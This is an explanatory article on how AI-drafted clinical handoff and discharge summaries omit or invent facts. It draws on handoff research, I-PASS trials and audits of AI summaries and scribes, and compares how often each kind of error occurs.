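# Omitted and fabricated facts in AI summaries for clinical handoffs

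## What are omissions and fabrications in a handoff summary?

A handoff (handover in British usage) is the transfer of information about a patient, and of responsibility for that patient, from one clinician or team to another. It happens at every change of shift and whenever a patient moves to another ward or leaves the hospital. The clinician who takes over often does not know the patient and works at first from a short summary, which may be spoken, written or both. AI systems now draft many of the written summaries. A draft can omit something the receiver needs or include something false, and a check that catches false statements may miss omissions entirely.

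*Tool: Handoff*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a handoff as a transfer of information, authority and responsibility. The outgoing clinician stays accountable until the incoming one acknowledges the transfer. Much of the handoff in the agency's example concerns work still to be done. A resident (a doctor in specialist training) hands an unstable patient to the night team. The patient needs a breathing treatment every two hours and a blood gas test after each one, and somebody has to look at the results. The two doctors discuss what to do depending on the results, and the night resident gets a chance to repeat the plan back.

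Three forms of handoff come up most often in work on AI summaries. The most common is the change of shift, or sign-out. An older AHRQ primer used "signout" for passing on information and "handoff" for passing on responsibility, but the agency's current definition of a handoff covers both. Sign-out is difficult because, according to *Handoffs and Handovers*, a glossary entry on AHRQ's patient safety site, PSNet, someone who has spent hours on a patient gives a brief summary to a colleague who has other unfamiliar patients to learn about at the same time. Nights are harder still because, according to *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, the doctor on duty covers more patients, does not know most of them, and has less supervision from senior colleagues.

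In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) list uncertain diagnoses, fast-changing plans and lack of time among the obstacles to handing off a patient from the emergency department to a ward. They also note that staff often do this handoff verbally and without much structure.

At discharge, the receiver may be a family doctor, a rehabilitation unit or a nursing home, and the main document is the discharge summary. Its core is the "brief hospital course", an account of what happened during the stay. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) point out in *OmitEHR* that clinicians write this part as free narrative, whereas other sections often follow a template.

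Omissions have long been a problem in handoff summaries of all kinds. AHRQ PSNet attributes them to oversight, haste and lack of structure, and adds that even a fairly thorough summary may miss a nuance that matters later.

### The I-PASS format

The best-known remedy is a fixed structure. Amy Starmer and her team developed I-PASS in 2011, and medical errors fell after a group of hospitals adopted it together with training. The name is a mnemonic for five parts, which AHRQ's *Tool: I-PASS* sets out as follows:

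- Illness severity: stable, unstable, or a "watcher", meaning a patient who might get worse.
- Patient summary: a summary statement, the events that led to the admission, the hospital course or treatment plan, and the current assessment.
- Action list: what the receiver has to do, by when, and who owns each task.
- Situation awareness and contingency planning: what is going on, and what to do if a foreseeable problem arises.
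- Synthesis by receiver: the receiver sums up what they heard, asks questions and restates the key tasks.

The review *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* singles out I-PASS as a good fit for transfers from emergency departments to wards because it explicitly includes severity, tasks, contingencies and the receiver's synthesis.

A person or an AI can write the first four parts in advance, but the fifth, "synthesis by receiver", requires the receiver to take part. The I-PASS Study Group made this point about paper handoff sheets in *Variation in printed handoff documents* (2015), but still recommended printing the fifth part's name on the sheet as a reminder. If someone reads an AI draft without discussing it, the handoff lacks the step in which a question might bring out a missing fact.

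### What AI systems draft, and how widely

Epic, which sells the most widely used hospital records software in the United States, offers most of the relevant kinds of summary. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* lists end-of-shift nursing notes meant to brief the next shift, summaries of hospital and clinic patients' charts, discharge summaries that recount a stay, and visit notes drafted from the recorded conversation between clinician and patient. Only the nursing notes and discharge summaries are handoff documents in the strict sense, but a chart summary serves the same purpose when a doctor taking over a ward reads it.

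Hartman and colleagues built an early system for writing emergency department handoff notes. Fixed rules copied in laboratory results, vital signs and medications, and a language model, Llama 2, wrote the history, possible diagnoses and plan. Llama 2, now several generations old, could take in only 4,096 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so a second model first selected the sentences most likely to matter, and Llama 2 never received the rest. Current models can take in far more of a chart at once, but summarizing it still requires selecting what to include.

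In February 2026 Epic reported that clinicians were using its chart-summary feature over 16 million times a month, nearly three times the level of November 2025. In August, Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reported that Epic's summaries for clinicians and nurses were in use at more than 300 health systems, and that its tool for drafting bedside nursing documentation from conversations was live at 11. TechTarget reported, citing Epic, that clinicians finish discharge summaries 20 to 30% faster with Epic's AI.

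Some hospitals have built their own tools. Stanford's ChatEHR lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's whole record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,075 trained users and 23,000 sessions in the three months after launch. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind all these tools.) Summaries were the most frequent request. The same team had earlier piloted a shift summary for nurses, based on the measurements and medications charted during the shift, and six nurses judged the drafts. *Why some hospitals are making their own ChatGPTs for patient records* (Trang, 2026) reports that by mid-January 2026, 1,450 of roughly 7,000 eligible Stanford clinicians were using ChatEHR, and about 70 clinicians at Penn Medicine were testing a similar tool, Chart Hero.

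AI summaries are clearly common, but it is much less clear how many handoffs rely on them, because none of these figures counts handoffs. Epic describes its chart summaries mainly as a way to prepare for visits. The broadest figure in circulation covers physicians' use of AI in general, which was 81% in an American Medical Association survey cited by Garewal (2026) in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*.

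### Omissions, commission errors and fabrications

Every summary has a source record, which is the chart, notes or conversation transcript it was made from. A commission error is a false statement in the summary. It either alters a fact in the record or has no basis in the record, in which case it is a fabrication.

Shah and colleagues make the same distinction in different terms. They use "hallucination" for a statement that the record does not support, such as a procedure that nobody documented, and "inaccuracy" for one that contradicts the record, such as a laboratory value of 5.0 where the chart has 3.5. But Lin and colleagues use "hallucination" for any statement without support in the record, which would include the wrong laboratory value. Two papers can therefore report different hallucination rates for the same set of summaries, so readers have to check what each one counted.

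An omission is a fact in the source record that the receiver needs and the summary lacks. A fact that nobody charted doesn't count as an omission, even though the receiver still lacks it. A fact is critical if leaving it out or misstating it could lead to serious harm before anyone corrects the error.

Omissions and commission errors differ basically in how a checker finds them. To find a commission error, a checker compares each statement in the summary with the record. There are few statements to check because the summary is short. The comparison usually gives a definite result, but that result can mislead if the chart is wrong about the patient, since a faithful summary will repeat the chart's mistake.

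A summary doesn't list what it leaves out, so a checker has to start from the record to find omissions. A missing detail isn't necessarily an omission, because most of the record rightly stays out of the summary. Lin and colleagues collected 5,000 hospital admissions, with about 580 sentences of notes each, and had a language model compare every sentence with the hospital course that a clinician had written. Only 5.9% of the sentences appeared directly in the hospital course, 30.5% were indirectly connected to something in it, and 63.5% had no connection. These labels are approximate, since they agreed only moderately with those of two clinicians who checked a sample.

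So a missing sentence is an error only if it belonged in the summary. Lin and colleagues therefore separate coverage from salience. Coverage is whether the summary contains the sentence's content, which is again a comparison of texts. Salience is how strongly the content deserves a place, which they measure as the probability that a clinician would have included it, given the rest of the record. This definition is workable, but it takes past practice as the standard, and Lin and colleagues concede that clinicians' own summaries may lack important information.

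Clinicians also disagree about which omissions matter. Lin and colleagues showed two board-certified clinicians 250 possible omissions that their system had found in AI-written hospital courses. Both clinicians confirmed 71 as clinically meaningful, and only one confirmed another 70. Of a separate 250 candidates, which a general-purpose language model had ranked by importance, both confirmed 17 and only one confirmed another 66. The study covered only 25 admissions, and neither reviewer had treated the patients. Even so, the count of omissions in this material could double if one reviewer's vote were enough.

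Some of the disagreement probably comes from the missing context, because what belongs in a summary depends on who will read it. A blood test due tonight is essential to the night doctor but matters little to a family doctor two weeks later.

In a 2015 study, the I-PASS Study Group compared the printed handoff sheets of nine children's services in the United States and Canada. Of 23 possible items, only name, age, weight and medications appeared on all nine sheets. Allergies appeared on six. An expert panel then agreed unanimously that 15 items were essential, including allergies and action items. The panel debated code status (whether staff should attempt resuscitation) at length and placed it among the recommended items, with the weakest rating of any. Experts can evidently agree in advance on some of the facts that matter, at least for one type of patient and one type of document.

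The word "omission" can cause confusion because, in medicine, an "error of omission" can also mean care that a patient should have received but did not. This falls under the standard definition of medical error quoted in *Implementation of a standardized handoff system (I-PASS)*, which includes "the failure of a planned action to be completed as intended". An omission in a summary is missing information, which may or may not lead to missed care. A night doctor may find the missing fact in the chart and act on it, or may read a complete summary and still forget a test.

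### One patient and four flawed summaries

A hypothetical 70-year-old man is on a medical ward with poor kidney function. In the afternoon, a blood test showed potassium high enough to threaten his heart rhythm. The day team treated it, but such treatment can wear off within hours, so they ordered a repeat test for 22:00. His chart also records a penicillin allergy. Years ago the drug caused anaphylaxis, a sudden allergic reaction that can kill. The day doctor goes home at 20:00 and the night doctor takes over with an AI-drafted summary.

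A sound summary would mark him as a watcher and describe the high potassium and its treatment. Its action list would tell the night doctor to check the repeat potassium at 22:00, and its contingency plan would explain what to do if the level is still high. It would also include the penicillin allergy and the past anaphylaxis. None of the five letters of I-PASS stands for allergies, so a draft could fill every part of the format and still omit them.

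Each of the following drafts has one flaw and is otherwise correct.

1. The draft describes the high potassium and the treatment but leaves out the repeat test. The night doctor believes that the day team has dealt with the problem and that no potassium task remains for the night. She may have no definite view of the current level, because nothing prompts her to ask.

2. The draft contains the statement that the repeat potassium was normal. At 20:00 no repeat result exists, so this is a fabrication. The night doctor believes that the laboratory has measured the potassium again, that it is back in the normal range, and that the matter is closed.

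3. The draft leaves out the penicillin allergy. If summaries at this hospital normally list allergies, the night doctor believes that the patient has none. If they normally don't, she has no belief about it either way. (A draft with the line "no known allergies" would contain a commission error instead.)

4. The draft gives the penicillin allergy correctly and adds an allergy to sulfonamide antibiotics, which appears nowhere in the chart. The night doctor believes, correctly, that penicillin could kill this patient. She also believes that he must not have sulfonamides, which is false.

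## What does research on handoffs between people show?

Clinicians often leave out facts that the next clinician needs, but still tend to believe that the handoff went well. Researchers have paid less attention to false statements. One group counted both kinds of error in one hospital's medication lists. Omissions outnumbered false entries by about three to one, but a larger share of the false entries could have caused severe harm. Training and a fixed format make handoffs more complete. Errors in care have often fallen too, though it is hard to tell how much of this is due to fewer omissions.

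### What receivers found missing

In *Communication failures in patient sign-out and suggestions for improvement*, Arora, Johnson and colleagues (2005) interviewed 26 interns (doctors in their first year of residency) who had taken over 82 patients from other interns. The interns described 25 incidents that followed from a poor sign-out (handoff), and 21 similar "worst events" they had been involved in. The two main types of failure were omitted content, such as medications, active problems and pending tests, and failure-prone processes, such as a sign-out without a face-to-face discussion. In nearly all cases, the failure left the receiving intern uncertain about a decision, which can lead to repeated or unnecessary tests.

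Interviews like these show what kinds of failure occur, but not how often. They also miss omissions that the receiver never discovered and false statements that the receiver went on believing.

Horwitz, Moin and Krumholz (2008), in *Consequences of inadequate sign-out for patient care*, worked from audio recordings of more than 500 sign-outs. They linked missing information to delays in diagnosis and treatment, near misses and duplicated work. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Sign-out inadequacies during transfers really do endanger patients* (2008) gives details of what the sign-outs, from internal medicine wards at Yale-New Haven Hospital, lacked:

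- The patient's current condition. Without it, interns struggled to decide whom to see first or to recognize that someone was getting worse.
- Guidance on likely events overnight, which caused some of the most serious problems. One patient had had repeated seizures during her stay, and the sign-out did not explain which treatment worked for her.
- A task, such as following up an earlier test. An abnormal result could then go unnoticed.
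- Instructions for a task. One intern had to stop an insulin drip without knowing which insulin injections should replace it.
- The reason for a task, which an intern needs when something unexpected happens.

Most of these gaps concern what the receiver should do next. The missing repeat potassium test in the hypothetical case above belongs with them.

*What are covering doctors told about their patients?* measures the content of 503 sign-outs from 88 sessions, evidently the same recordings. The median sign-out took 35 seconds. Only 50% of the spoken sign-outs and 38% of the written ones described the patient's current clinical condition. Even when the spoken and written versions were combined, only 62% covered the condition, the hospital course and whether there was anything left to do. The receiver asked no questions in 59% of the sign-outs, so the conversation did little to guard against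 gaps. Spoken sign-outs were more complete when the sender knew the patient and felt responsible for them, and when there was a comprehensive written sign-out. When doctors signed out the same patient more than once in a day, 22% of the repeated sign-outs contained omissions or mischaracterized data.

A covering doctor can sometimes recover a fact missing from a handoff by looking in the chart or asking a nurse. Over six days in 2012, hospitalists (doctors who work only on hospital wards) at Yale-New Haven logged 124 inquiries about their patients. They used the written sign-out for 89 of these and found it sufficient by itself for 27. It is somewhat reassuring that they evidently had other sources, but a doctor will look for a missing fact only if there is a reason to think it exists.

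More recent studies, most of them small, suggest that basic problems remain. Ibrahim (2025), in *Audit of the Handover in Resident Doctors’ First On-call Rota*, followed 57 shift changes in and around Blackburn, England. There was no handover at eight of them, and the doctors handed over both in person and in writing at only 16. *Evaluating observed and perceived experiences of operating room to paediatric critical care* includes a survey of staff who transfer children from surgery to critical care, in which 22% acknowledged that information was missed during the handoff and 37% felt at least sometimes that they had received too little information about the patient. Only 31% of those invited responded, so people with complaints may be overrepresented.

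### Too much information and too little

Passing on more information may not fix omissions, because clinicians already pass on a great deal that the receiver may not need. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes a simulated Friday evening in Geneva. Thirty hospital doctors each took over four patients, answered calls from a nurse, and then signed out six patients to a colleague. Three senior doctors agreed on a list of essential content for each sign-out. On average, the participants conveyed 52% of the listed content, and about 63% of what they conveyed was not on the list.

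The gaps included important decisions. None of the doctors thought of stopping ibuprofen for a patient whose rash looked like a drug allergy. More than half of the sign-outs contained nothing about problems that might come up later. Supervisors did no better than residents despite having 6.5 more years of practice on average. They conveyed 51% of the essential content, compared with 53% for residents. Only two of the 30 doctors had ever been trained in sign-out.

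The doctors whose sign-outs were most complete also had the highest share of relevant information in them. Some of this correlation is automatic, because both measures rise with the number of essential items conveyed. Even so, it suggests that the doctors differed in how well they selected facts, and that asking all of them to include more would not have fixed the weaker sign-outs.

However, the experts' list is an imperfect standard. It omitted how ill the patient was in four of the eight cases and a contingency plan in three, although both are part of I-PASS. Some of the "unnecessary" information was probably useful. The experts also drew up their list in a discussion, without going through the simulated shift themselves.

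A sign-out can also include a fact but make it easy to miss. In *Improving in hospital handoffs* (2019), Vineet Arora, who led the 2005 interviews, describes a typical sign-out for a patient admitted with a blood clot and treated with heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. On the fifth day the patient has a gastrointestinal bleed. The sign-out still opens with the clot and the heparin, and lists the bleed as problem number ten, after nutrition and intravenous fluids. This document would pass a check for omissions, but a night doctor with 35 seconds per patient might not read as far as number ten.

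People giving a handoff are poor judges of what they have communicated. For *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication* (2010), Chang, Arora and colleagues held 52 interviews with pediatric interns on both sides of handoffs, covering 72 patients. They asked the outgoing interns to predict what their colleagues would list as the most important information about each patient, and then asked the colleagues. In 60% of cases, the sender had not communicated the item they considered most important, although they believed they had. The two sides also disagreed about the reasons behind 60% of the items. Both sides still rated the handoffs highly.

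The interns had good conditions for handing off patients. According to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010), they met in a room set aside for handoffs, where more experienced doctors supervised them. They could also consult the written handoffs during the interviews.

An item counted as communicated only if the receiver listed it among the important ones, so this 60% is not an omission rate. The sender may have mentioned an item that the receiver thought minor or forgot. Tasks were communicated 65% of the time and guidance on what to expect 69%, but general knowledge about the patient only 38%. A plain instruction to check the potassium at 22:00 is therefore more likely to register than a paragraph about kidney function from which the receiver has to work out the same task.

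Senders also leave things out because they assume the receiver already knows them. In *Patient handoff from the perspective of nursing teams in hemodialysis units*, nursing staff said that they see the same patients every day and so don't need to pass everything on. One recalled a second-shift technician who had not heard that a patient was to have dialysis without heparin.

### Medication lists compared with charts

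None of the studies discussed so far counts omissions and commission errors separately. Three of the researchers from the 2005 interviews later worked on a study that did this for medications.

In January 2006, ten interns at one hospital agreed to let the team examine their daily written sign-outs. The sign-outs were word-processor files with no link to the medical record, so the interns had to update them by hand. For each day, the team compared the medications on the sign-out with the medication administration record in the patient's chart. A drug in the chart but not on the sign-out was an omission, and a drug on the sign-out but not in the chart was a commission error. A mismatch counted only if the intern had not updated the sign-out within 24 hours. The team also excluded discharge days and on-call days, when interns might make less effort to update the sign-outs.

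The charts of 165 patients yielded 6,942 medication entries. Of these, 1,876 (27%) involved a mismatch, and about four in five mismatches were omissions. A drug left off the list for a week would count several times in that total, so the team also counted each error once, on the day it first appeared, and then rated how much harm it could do.

| | Omissions | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| First-time errors | 580 | 188 |
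| Share that lasted beyond the first day | 68% | 53% |
| Could cause severe harm | 65 (11%) | 72 (38%) |

The published numbers are slightly inconsistent. The two counts of first-time errors add up to 768, but the stated total is 758. The team also reports 382 lasting omissions, which is 66% of 580 rather than 68%, and a breakdown by severity implies 588 omissions. These gaps are too small to affect any of the comparisons.

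The two kinds of error produced similar numbers of potentially severe mistakes, 65 and 72, even though omissions were three times as common. This is probably partly because the team counted every missing drug as an omission, whether or not the night doctor needed to know about it. Under the stricter definition used here, there would be fewer omissions and a larger share would be serious.

Omissions may have lasted longer than commission errors because an intern editing yesterday's list can see a drug that should no longer be there but can't see one that is missing. Of the omissions that could cause severe harm, 48% lasted beyond the first day, compared with 70% of the less serious ones, perhaps because interns and their colleagues watch high-risk drugs more closely. The team found no link between severity and persistence for commission errors. Among potentially severe errors, then, omissions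 do not seem to have lasted any longer than commission errors.

There are several reasons not to apply these figures directly to AI summaries. The harm ratings describe potential harm, and the team did not track whether the errors harmed anyone. The study covers ten interns, one month and one type of fact. Many of the commission errors were probably stale entries, such as a drug that the doctors had stopped but nobody had deleted. Doctors may find these easier or harder to spot than fabrications, which were never true. Software can also now copy the current medication list into a summary, which the team recommended to reduce mismatches.

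In *REAMINAS*, researchers traced discrepancies in the medication history recorded at emergency admission and found that a significant number were still in the discharge letter, some of them involving high-risk drugs. They consider it conceivable that family doctors then copy such errors into patients' long-term medication plans, although the clinical effects have not been thoroughly studied.

### What the I-PASS studies can show about omissions

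If omissions cause harm, more complete handoffs should make care safer. The largest tests of this idea are studies of I-PASS, the five-part format described above. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports on nine children's hospital programs in the United States and Canada. At each site, researchers measured errors for six months, introduced the program over the next six, then measured errors for another six months at the same time of year as the first measurement.

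Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors, including those that harmed no one, fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, meaning injuries due to medical error, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. Handoffs also became more complete. The researchers checked written handoffs for nine elements, including action lists, contingency plans, allergies and medication lists, and spoken handoffs for five. All of these elements became more common. Spoken handoffs took no longer than before.

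A before-and-after study has no comparison group, so something else that changed during the same months could explain the results. But adverse events that no one could have prevented stayed level, at 3.0 per 100 admissions before and 2.8 after, which would be surprising if patients had become less ill. The sites also started at different times, so a single outside event is an unlikely explanation. The nurses who collected the data knew which period they were in, but the two doctors who classified each incident did not.

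It is much harder to attribute the improvement to fewer omissions, because the program had several parts, including the format, a workshop, role-play, observation with feedback, and a campaign to change habits. Residents also learned to repeat back what they had heard, which can correct false statements too. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which parts mattered most.

Including more information in handoffs may do little to reduce related errors. More of the written handoffs included a medication list after the program, but the rate of medication errors, the largest category, hardly changed (12.0 per 100 admissions before and 11.1 after). Many of these errors probably arise when someone prescribes or gives a drug, and a better handoff would not prevent them.

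At three of the nine sites, errors did not fall significantly, although handoffs had improved at every site. At one, the rate fell from 20.8 to 16.6, a drop of a fifth that could still be due to chance with only about 350 admissions in each period. At another it barely changed, from 19.0 to 20.2. At the third it rose from 22.1 to 26.0, which could also be chance. The researchers suggest that these sites may have counted errors differently or applied the program inconsistently, or that the study was too small to detect a change at a single site. Another possible explanation is that the improved handoffs still left out important information. The reviewers checked, for example, whether a handoff contained a clearly written to-do list, but a clear list can still omit the task that matters most that night.

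*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) describes the program's extension to 32 hospitals, including community hospitals and services for adults. The share of written handoffs that usually or always contained all the key elements rose from 10% to 74%, and the share of spoken ones from 20% to 66%. Residents reported 47% fewer harms from poor handoffs, with major harms falling from 1.7 to 0.9 per resident per year and minor harms from 17.5 to 9.3.

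This study is weaker evidence on safety than the 2014 one, even though it covers more hospitals. Its harm figures come from surveys in which residents recalled the past few weeks and judged for themselves whether a handoff was to blame. About 59% of residents responded. Everyone involved knew that the program was under way, and residents who have just had handoff training may judge handoffs differently. Several of the researchers also hold equity in a company that helps hospitals adopt I-PASS, though a statistical team with no ties to the company analyzed the data.

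A smaller study found more complete handoffs but no significant change in the patient outcomes it measured. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, adapted the I-PASS format for orthopedic surgery at two trauma centers. In a survey before the change, 77% of responding staff attributed the most serious handoff-related harm they had witnessed to missing or inadequate information. Eighteen months after the change, eight of nine elements appeared more often in written handoffs. Rates of readmission, infection, blood clots and delirium did not differ significantly between about 1,000 patients before the change and about 1,000 after it.

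The missing information may still have caused harm. Readmissions and infections have many causes, and the study may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Stenquist and colleagues also point out that their method, which follows the 2014 study, can't measure whether a handoff is accurate. A reviewer who checks only whether a handoff includes an antibiotic plan will give a wrong plan the same credit as a correct one.

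## How often do AI summaries omit facts, and how often do they invent them?

Most researchers who have checked AI-written summaries and notes found more omissions than false statements. Their estimates of the gap vary widely, and a large audit from August 2026 found more false statements than omissions. Only a few small studies cover handoffs. The rest cover other documents, such as clinic notes, and many of them tested models from 2023 or 2024 that are now several generations old.

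### Summaries written for handoffs

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff* (2025) describes a trial at NYU Langone Health in New York. Between February and April 2024, GPT-4 wrote summaries in the I-PASS format for 50 patients moving from the emergency department to a ward, and emergency clinicians rated them during their shifts. The median score for quality and usefulness was 4 out of 5. The clinicians had safety concerns about three of the patients (6%). They noted omissions six times, including missing medications and laboratory results. They disagreed eight times with how GPT-4 had described the patient's stability, vital signs or tests so far.

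The difference between six and eight is too small to show which kind of error is more common. The raters were also the senders, so they knew the patients and could recognize a wrong description, but they may not have noticed when a summary left out something a ward doctor would need. The interns Chang and colleagues interviewed in 2010 had the same difficulty with their own handoffs.

*Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o's summaries of 31 recorded phone calls in which doctors arranged to send patients with suspected major heart attacks to another hospital. Two residents listened to each call and rated its summary. They described more omissions than plain inaccuracies, and the missing details included laboratory tests, relevant history and examination findings. In several of the inaccuracies,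 the summary listed a drug as given when the referring doctor had only considered it or had it ready.

The residents also marked reasonable inferences as hallucinations. One patient had cirrhosis and an altered mental state, and GPT-4o named the likely link, a brain disorder caused by liver disease. Nobody on the call had mentioned it, but under the definitions used here it is not a fabrication, because it has a basis in the source record. The raters agreed with each other only slightly (an average kappa of 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the study gives a rough idea of the errors but no reliable rate.

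How often a system invents facts depends partly on what its developers ask the model to write. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool for hospitals in Taiwan. In testing, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers tightened the instructions and required nurses to confirm every note, but they still considered the risk unacceptable. The software now displays the recorded vital signs directly. Hartman and colleagues' system took a similar approach, using fixed rules to copy them in.

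### Summaries of emergency visits and charts

The most detailed count of both kinds of error comes from Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. They had GPT-4 write a discharge summary from the doctor's note for each of 100 emergency visits at the University of California, San Francisco, none of which led to a hospital admission. Two emergency medicine residents compared each summary with the note and found omissions in 47% of the summaries, fabrications in 42%, and inaccuracies (statements that contradict the note) in 10%. A third had no errors.

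By these percentages, omissions and fabrications look about equally common. The published list of individual errors contains 64 omissions, 48 fabrications and 10 inaccuracies. But in 15 of the fabrications, GPT-4 was guessing at identifying details that had been blanked out of the notes, and a hospital's own charts would not have these blanks. Without those 15, there are 64 omissions and 43 fabrications and inaccuracies combined.

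Another 24 fabrications concerned follow-up, such as advice on when to return to the emergency department. Williams and colleagues point out that this advice was often appropriate for the patient. When they did not count the filled blanks or the invented follow-up advice as errors, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33% to 47%. In a handoff, however, some invented follow-up should still count as an error. One summary mentioned follow-up with rheumatology and neurology that was not in the note, and a family doctor who reads this may assume that somebody has arranged it.

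Omissions were most common in the physical examination (20% of summaries) and the history of the current complaint (10%). Fabrications and inaccuracies were concentrated in the plan, where the clinician taking over looks for tasks.

One emergency physician scored the potential harm of every GPT-4 error from 0 to 7. The scores averaged 0.57 overall, 0.70 for inaccuracies, 0.67 for omissions and 0.42 for fabrications. The highest score, a 6, was for a blank that GPT-4 filled by writing that a patient with migraine had vertigo, probably from a stroke. Two omissions scored 4. One summary left out that staff had activated the emergency stroke protocol, and another left out an eye pressure measurement.

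The study used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so its rates are weak evidence about current models. It also tested the older GPT-3.5. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the share of summaries with fabrications fell from 64% to 42% and the share with inaccuracies from 36% to 10%, but the share with omissions only fell from 50% to 47%. GPT-4's summaries were also about a third shorter, which makes it harder to include everything. A comparison of two old models doesn't establish a trend, but it suggests that a model can become much more accurate without getting much better at selecting what to include.

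Studies that rely on users' comments tend to show a wider gap between omissions and fabrications. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians at UC San Diego who tried Epic's chart summaries in August and September 2024 and commented on 147 of them. Two reviewers sorted the comments by topic and found 46 mentions of missing information and 5 of hallucinated or erroneous information.

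Another 27 mentions concerned technical limits. The tool ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only 8,192 tokens, so it sometimes summarized just two notes. Newer models should avoid most such omissions, but physicians also frequently found that summaries left out facts from notes the tool had read. One summary left out that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant.

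Nobody asked the physicians to check every statement against the chart, so their comments, like the 2005 interviews with interns, include only the errors that someone noticed. The study therefore probably undercounts both omissions and fabrications by unknown amounts, and 46 to 5 is not a ratio of error rates.

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital pilot in which users rated only 47 of 815 AI responses. They gave 16 reasons for negative ratings, including 6 omissions, 2 factual errors and 1 hallucination.

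Counting only "hallucinations" can make false statements look rarer than they are. In physicians' feedback on 100 summaries from a live deployment, Stanford (2026) reported omissions in 25%, hallucinations in 2% and inaccuracies in 20%. Comparing omissions with hallucinations alone would leave out the inaccuracies, which make up most of the false statements.

A systematic search can turn up many more omissions than voluntary comments do. The review by Lin and colleagues described earlier found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary from a newer model (Gemini 2.5 Pro), counting each omission that at least one clinician confirmed. The clinicians saw only the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each summary, so there may have been more. The study did not count false statements.

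### Notes drafted from recorded conversations

AI scribes, which record a visit and draft a note from it, have been audited more often than chart summaries, and people sometimes confuse the two. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean error rate of about 26% across five scribe platforms, with omissions making up roughly three quarters of the errors. An industry analysis by Heymann (2026) cites these figures but wrongly describes their source as a Mayo Clinic study of chart summaries. The study appeared in the journal *Mayo Clinic Proceedings: Digital Health*, but its researchers work in Oregon and Washington, DC.

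Anderson and colleagues played recordings of 14 simulated clinic visits to five AI scribes and checked the notes against a list of key facts for each visit. On average, 26.3% of the key facts were missing or wrong, and omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. For the one free product, 46% of the facts were missing or wrong, compared with 17 to 23% for the four commercial products. Of 13 errors that could have caused severe harm or death, nine involved omissions. In one case, two scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

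Two earlier audits also found mostly omissions:

- Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, gave ChatGPT-4 transcripts of simulated visits. They counted 23.6 errors per case, of which 86.3% were omissions.
- Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, had residents read out scripts based on real visits while two commercial scribes listened. The residents found 127 errors in 44 notes. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

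The range of 54 to 86% rests on less evidence than it seems to, because Kernberg and colleagues and Anderson and colleagues used the same 14 simulated visits, so their results are not independent. Both also worked from lists of expected facts, which reveal every omission, but a checker has to look separately for fabrications. Biro and colleagues tested two products with the same method and found almost the same number of errors in each (66 and 61) but a different mix, so some of the variation between studies is probably real.

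*One note in three*, the August 2026 audit by Fox, Markham and colleagues, found a very different mix of errors. Three commercial scribes wrote 565 notes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with real patients. An AI model searched each note 12 times for errors. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each possible error, and a third settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, with at least one in 31.3% of the notes. Commission errors made up about 63% of the findings and omissions 23%, with omissions appearing in 15.4% of the notes.

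The findings seem sound. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 in a blind review, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. Some of the false statements were names, sexes and dates that the scribes made up because the setup gave them no patient record. Leaving these out lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

The low share of omissions largely reflects how Fox and colleagues counted them. The models checking suspected errors had to reject one if there was any defensible reason to do so. They can easily confirm that a drug in the note never came up in the conversation, but they can nearly always find a reason why a missing detail wasn't needed. They accepted 24.6% of the suspected fabrications and 6.1% of the suspected omissions. When Fox and colleagues had a model re-examine 40 rejected omissions, it attributed ten of the rejections to the supposedly missing fact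 appearing elsewhere in the note.

The search also favored false statements, since only one of its 11 targeted passes looked for omissions. In a sample of 115 notes, omissions made up 31% of all suspected errors, so even if every suspected error had been accepted, the share of omissions would have been far below that in the earlier audits. The overall error rate, however, depended heavily on strictness. A more lenient instruction raised the share of these 115 notes with at least one error from 28% to 97%.

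### What applies to handoffs

A handoff summary usually draws on a chart, which is much longer than the transcript of a clinic visit. The recordings that Anderson and colleagues used lasted 13 minutes on average, whereas each hospital admission that Lin and colleagues collected had hundreds of sentences of notes. A handoff summary therefore has to select from more material, so omissions could well be more common in handoffs than in clinic notes. Kernberg and colleagues found that accuracy fell as transcripts grew longer and contained more facts, though the evidence is borderline and comes from 14 cases and an old model.

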